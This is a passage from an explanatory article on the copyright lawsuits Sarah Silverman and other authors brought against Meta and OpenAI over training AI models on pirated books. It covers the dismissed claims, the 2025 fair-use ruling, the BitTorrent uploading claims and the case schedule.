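The lawyers' other clue was the size of OpenAI's book collections. OpenAI had disclosed that 15 per cent of GPT-3's training data came from two collections, Books1 and Books2, but did not describe them further. Books2 appeared to be 42 times the size of an older collection of about 7,000 books, so the lawyers estimated that it held 294,000 titles. They argued that only shadow libraries such as Library Genesis had ever offered that many. This was a reasonable guess, but it assumed that the books in both collections were of similar length. It also concerned GPT-3, whereas ChatGPT by then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had refused to publish details of GPT-4's data.

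### Books3 and the case against Meta

Meta had disclosed much more, so the lawyers didn't need to question Llama. The *Complaint* (2023) against Meta began with the company's paper introducing the model. The paper listed 85 gigabytes of books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of books no longer under copyright, and from a dataset called Books3.

Books3 was part of the Pile, a larger collection of text that the research group EleutherAI had released in December 2020. EleutherAI said at the time that Books3 came from Bibliotik, a shadow library, and that it had included Books3 because books were "invaluable" for training models to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. The person who assembled Books3 had said publicly that it held 196,640 books and represented "all of Bibliotik". The lawyers found their clients' books in Books3 and attached a list.

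This is much stronger evidence than the summaries because it doesn't depend on interpreting a chatbot's output. Meta had named the dataset, and the books were in it. Meta had also called its training data "publicly available", which was true of Books3 in the sense that anyone could download it. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that being able to download a book doesn't give anyone a licence to copy it. The dispute with Meta was therefore mostly about whether the copying was legal, while the plaintiffs still had to prove that OpenAI had copied the books at all.

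### The claims that failed early

The authors made six claims in each suit, and both companies quickly asked the court to dismiss five of them. Neither company yet challenged the central claim that copying the books for training infringed copyright. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful. The early orders therefore did not decide whether ChatGPT had trained on *The Bedwetter* or whether training was fair use.

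| What the authors alleged | Against Meta | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the books for training was infringement | Not challenged | Not challenged |
| The model itself is a derivative work | Dismissed, November 2023 | Not challenged |
| The company is liable for infringing output | Dismissed, November 2023 | Dismissed, February 2024 |
| The company removed copyright information | Dismissed, November 2023 | Dismissed, February 2024 |
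| Unfair competition | Dismissed, November 2023 | Dismissed in part, February 2024; the rest, July 2024 |
| Negligence | Dismissed for good, November 2023 | Dismissed, February 2024 |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed, November 2023 | Dismissed, February 2024 |

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled first, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (20 November 2023). The plaintiffs had argued that Llama was itself a derivative work because it couldn't function without the expressive information it had extracted from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical". Under the Copyright Act, a derivative work recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, and he saw no way to understand Llama as an adaptation of anyone's book. The musical of *The Bedwetter* fits the definition because it retells Silverman's childhood with the book's characters and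 jokes, whereas nobody could recognise her memoir in a list of Llama's weights.

His reasoning is convincing as applied to the authors' theory, which would make every model a derivative work of every book in its training data. It is less obviously right for a book that a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model's weights encode all or much of a book nearly word for word, the model itself may be an infringing copy or derivative work. That argument would help J. K. Rowling more than Kadrey, judging by the failed attempt to extract *Sandman Slim*.

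The authors had also claimed that all of Llama's output was a derivative work, but Chhabria pointed out that they hadn't described any of it. They relied on an earlier case in which the owners of copyrighted songs performed at a bar didn't have to prove similarity. But those owners had sent someone to the bar who heard the actual songs, and the authors had no comparable evidence. Chhabria allowed them to rewrite every claim except negligence. When they filed a *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023) on 11 December, Silverman was one of thirteen named plaintiffs, among them Michael Chabon, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz. They revived none of the dismissed claims, according to NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors’ Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and kept only the claim about copying for training.

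Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reached similar conclusions about OpenAI on 12 February 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* (2024). Here the authors did have examples of output, but they hadn't explained how any of it resembled the wording of their books. The summaries also weakened their claim that OpenAI had removed copyright information, such as authors' names, during training. Martínez-Olguín noted that ChatGPT had repeatedly named the authors, and quoted the line "Silverman uses her sharp wit to lend a comedic touch".

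The judge let one secondary claim continue, under California's law against unfair business practices. She thought that using authors' books without permission to train a commercial product might be such a practice. But she warned in a footnote that federal copyright law might override this claim, an argument OpenAI had not yet made. She also told the authors to combine their case with Tremblay's and a third that Chabon and others had brought.

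OpenAI then asked Martínez-Olguín to dismiss the unfair-competition claim, and she did so on 30 July 2024. She held that it was "qualitatively the same as the direct copyright infringement claim", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Unfair Competition Claim in Sarah Silverman Case* (2024) reported, so the Copyright Act displaced it. She gave the authors no chance to rewrite it, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). That left only their claim that OpenAI had infringed copyright by copying their books for training.

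## What have the courts decided about the use of her book?

On 25 June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of the authors' books for training was fair use, so Silverman lost her main claim against the company. He also wrote that in most cases, training a model on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal. She is still suing Meta on the narrower claim that it uploaded pirated books while downloading them. The case against OpenAI is now before a judge in New York.

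Fair use is a defence in US law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Congress listed four factors for judges to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the defendant copied
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

The fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work, usually matters most. Copyright exists to give people a reason to write, and copying that takes away an author's sales weakens that reason. The company has to prove fair use. If it loses, it will often have to pay for a licence, but it doesn't necessarily have to stop using the work.

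### How Meta got the books

*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025) recounts that Meta first tried to pay for licences to use books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. But most publishers couldn't license books for AI training because the authors had kept that right, and only one publisher named a price.

In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen to find out whether training on its contents would improve Llama, planning to license similar books if it did. In spring 2023, after the question reached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the LibGen copies instead. It confirmed that LibGen held most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed, and stopped negotiating. In early 2024, it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries.

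Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors then suing it. Silverman was still one of them, but Michael Chabon was not. All thirteen said they would have been open to licensing their books, and that Meta never asked.

### Why Meta won

The first factor favoured Meta. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit emails, translate and write code. Courts call a use with a new purpose like this "transformative". Several of the authors had testified that they used language models for tasks such as finding recipes and getting tax advice. Meta expected to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years, which counted against it, but not enough to change the result.

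The authors also argued that copying from a pirate site could never be fair use. Chhabria thought this assumed the answer, since the fair use test is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, and found no evidence that they had helped the shadow libraries.

The second factor favoured the authors because their books are highly creative. Meta argued that it had extracted only statistics about features such as word order and grammar. Chhabria replied that writers express themselves by choosing and ordering words, so the statistics came from what copyright protects. He thought the same applied to factual books such as autobiographies. But this factor rarely decides a case.

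The third factor also favoured Meta, although it had copied every book whole. A model learns more from a whole book than from half of one, and Llama wasn't going to show the text to readers. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models repeat their training data, and could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 in 60 per cent of tests, using the Llama model most prone to repetition. These results apply only to the plaintiffs' books. An author whose book Llama had memorised might have had a much stronger case.

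On the fourth factor, the authors relied mainly on two arguments, and Chhabria called both "clear losers". They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but the 50 words it could reproduce were too few to replace a book. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, since anyone who copies a book could have paid for permission and authors would therefore win this factor every time.

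A third argument, market dilution, might have won. Under this theory, a model trained on books harms their authors by helping people produce competing books very quickly, even if none of them copies a passage. Meta and several law professors objected that only infringing output should count. Chhabria disagreed, because a reader can still buy a non-infringing AI-generated romance novel instead of one written by a person.

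But the authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon, but didn't establish whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with the plaintiffs' books, or how many sales the authors would lose. Nor did the expert show that Llama would be any worse at writing them if Meta had trained it without copyrighted books. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales, at least in the short period he studied. Chhabria admitted that the result "may be in significant tension with reality".

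He therefore said he had not declared Meta's training lawful, only that the authors had "made the wrong arguments". The ruling affected only those thirteen people because he had not certified a class. His prediction that other authors will often win isn't binding, since he didn't need it to decide this case. Two days later, Chhabria (2025) also rejected a revised claim that Meta had removed copyright information from the books. He reasoned that Meta couldn't have intended to help an infringement when the copying was fair use.

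Judge William Alsup, of the same court, had ruled on 23 June in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not (Willkie, *Fair Use or Foul Play*, 2026). Alsup dismissed the danger of competing books by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria thought this was a poor analogy because no schoolchild can produce countless books almost instantly.

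### Would AI-generated books compete with a memoir?

Chhabria's dilution theory may not help Silverman much, although he gave *The Bedwetter* as an example of the books at issue. He expected AI-generated romances, spy novels and gardening guides to take sales from human authors, but he was less sure about memoirs, "since by definition people read those works because of who wrote them." He wondered whether everyone who wanted to read Silverman's memoir would still choose it over AI-generated comic memoirs. He also warned that authors whose books are unlikely to face real competition from AI may not be able to defeat a fair-use defence.

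Silverman was already a television star when the book came out, which supports his view. A reader who wants to know how she came to stab Al Franken in the head with a pencil won't be satisfied with an invented childhood memoir by no one in particular.

However, some readers may be curious about Silverman without needing to hear the story from her. Chhabria thought that AI-generated biographies would hurt the lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, and a cheap AI-generated biography of Silverman or a free chatbot summary could take sales from her memoir in the same way. It would be hard to prove that training on copyrighted books caused the lost sales, because a model could learn most of her life story from interviews and reviews.

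Chhabria's argument also works best for famous people. An unknown writer's memoir of depression has to attract readers through its subject and style, and thousands of generated memoirs could make it hard to find. He made a similar point about novelists, writing that AI probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Even Silverman might lose some readers, since her book is sixteen years old and people browsing for a funny memoir may never come across it.

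He was raising a doubt, without evidence about the market for memoirs. He is probably right about *The Bedwetter*, though, and Silverman would have found dilution harder to prove than most of the other plaintiffs, who mainly write fiction. Her fame doesn't protect her from piracy, because a pirated copy of the book has the same content as a purchased one.

### The claims about uploading

Meta downloaded the shadow libraries with BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch small pieces of a file from one another. By default, a user's computer also uploads pieces to others, both during the download ("leeching") and after it ("seeding"). A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching. The authors therefore argue that Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it downloaded. Meta replies that this doesn't mean it uploaded any of their books.

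This is the distribution claim, which the authors added after November 2024. It survived the June 2025 ruling because neither side had asked for summary judgment on it. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed in June 2026, the authors' lawyers quote a former Meta employee who refused to torrent Anna's Archive in early 2024 and complained that re-uploading copyrighted material was "not very legal". Meta disputes how the lawyers describe these documents.

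The authors then asked to add a claim of contributory infringement, alleging that Meta had helped other BitTorrent users infringe copyright. Chhabria "reluctantly granted" the request on 25 March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, 2026). He thought the authors' lawyers should have made the claim sixteen months earlier, and that they had apparently noticed it only when Entrepreneur Media made it in a separate suit against Meta. The lawyers blamed Meta for producing evidence late, an explanation he called "a bunch of doubletalk".

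The judge allowed the contributory infringement claim mainly to protect authors who were not in court. If he certified a class and it went to trial on the distribution claim alone and lost, its members might be unable to sue for contributory infringement later. Meta also had to answer the same claim from Entrepreneur Media, so adding it to this case would do the company little harm.

The order also added three loan-out companies as plaintiffs. Performers often receive their income through such companies for tax reasons. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey seeks leave to file 4th Amended Complaint v. Meta* (2025) identifies them as the companies of Silverman, Golden and Coates. Eleven Eleven O'Clock Corporation is almost certainly Silverman's, because the June filing lists it immediately after her. She also remains a plaintiff under her own name.

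Hours before Chhabria's order, the Supreme Court had made contributory infringement claims harder to win. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated songs. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, explain that a provider is now liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

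The Cox decision is a problem for the authors because Meta wanted the books for itself and had no obvious reason to want strangers to have them. But Cox only supplied internet connections, while Meta used BitTorrent itself, so the decision may not apply as directly. It also doesn't affect the distribution claim, which concerns Meta's own uploading.

Meta's other defence is that any uploading was fair use too. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the company calls it "part-and-parcel" of obtaining training data. Meta says torrenting was the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk, and that BitTorrent users upload to one another by design.

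This defence looks weaker than Meta's defence of training. In his 2025 opinion, Chhabria cited testimony that users can change the default settings so that leeching doesn't always occur. Anyone who received pieces of a book from Meta could also use them to assemble and read the book, a substitution that Llama didn't make possible. The authors' lawyers have quoted a 2022 ruling in which Chhabria thought it "obvious" that sharing copyrighted music in this way is not fair use.

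Meta's records may settle some of this. On 11 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered the company to hand over the command histories of every server it used for torrenting, which may show how it configured the software. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October he told Meta to name the people who decided whether or how to seed. In three related cases, he also ordered Meta to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data. Someone deleted that data on or about 13 July 2023, six days after Silverman sued, but the timing alone doesn't prove an attempt to hide evidence.

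### The request to appeal and the schedule

Parties normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal, but in June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal part of his 2025 ruling immediately. They wanted the appeals court to decide whether downloading books from a shadow library can be fair use because the company later trains AI on them. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) notes that Alsup had analysed acquiring pirated books separately from training on them, while Chhabria had considered the two together. The authors left dilution for a later appeal, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026).

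Chhabria denied the authors' request for an early appeal on 8 July. In his order, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he conceded that the issue is difficult and that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases before long, and wanted the appeals court to receive all the issues in "a tidy package". A later appeal on dilution may be harder to win, because appeals courts generally work from the existing evidence, and the authors had almost none.

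The June filing sets out the schedule for summary judgment on the two uploading claims:

- 11 December 2026: the authors' opening brief
- 11 January 2027: Meta's brief
- 29 January and 12 February 2027: the authors' reply, then Meta's
- 25 February 2027: hearing

Chhabria kept the February hearing when he revised the calendar in October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). The trial on 3 May 2027 is for Entrepreneur Media's case, not Silverman's. He will consider certifying a class in her case only if the authors get past summary judgment. They want damages, the destruction of Meta's infringing copies and an order to stop the infringement.

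Other plaintiffs may present the evidence on dilution that was missing from Silverman's case. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related to* (2026) reports that in October, Chhabria accepted a proposed class action by Elsevier, Hachette and other publishers as related to hers. That suit includes claims about training, but a win for the publishers will not automatically revive Silverman's own training claim.

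### The OpenAI case in New York

In April 2025, the federal panel that groups similar lawsuits sent the OpenAI case to Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling it together with other copyright suits against the company. Silverman was still a plaintiff at the time.

That October, Stein refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. He thought a jury could find its detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* too similar to George R. R. Martin's novel. ChatGPT's summary of *The Bedwetter* is a weaker example because it is vague and partly wrong. The authors' original problem was proving that OpenAI had copied their books. That has become easier because the company, Van der Sar reports, has admitted using books from shadow libraries, though this doesn't establish that Silverman's was one of them.

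Summary-judgment motions followed in September 2026, and briefing ended in November. OpenAI's main defence is that training is fair use because a model learns patterns of language and doesn't replace the books. The authors object that OpenAI took whole books without paying for them to build a commercial product that can compete with them.

Chhabria's ruling doesn't bind Stein, who must follow the federal appeals court for New York. Chhabria's opinion discusses two of that court's decisions. In 2015, the court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that showed readers only snippets, which helps OpenAI. In 2024, the court ruled against the Internet Archive, which let people download complete books for free, and inferred harm to sales without requiring figures from the publishers. The authors would benefit if Stein also inferred harm without such figures. Chhabria refused to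 infer harm from Llama, partly because readers couldn't use it to get the books, and ChatGPT's answers about *The Bedwetter* were no substitute for reading it either.
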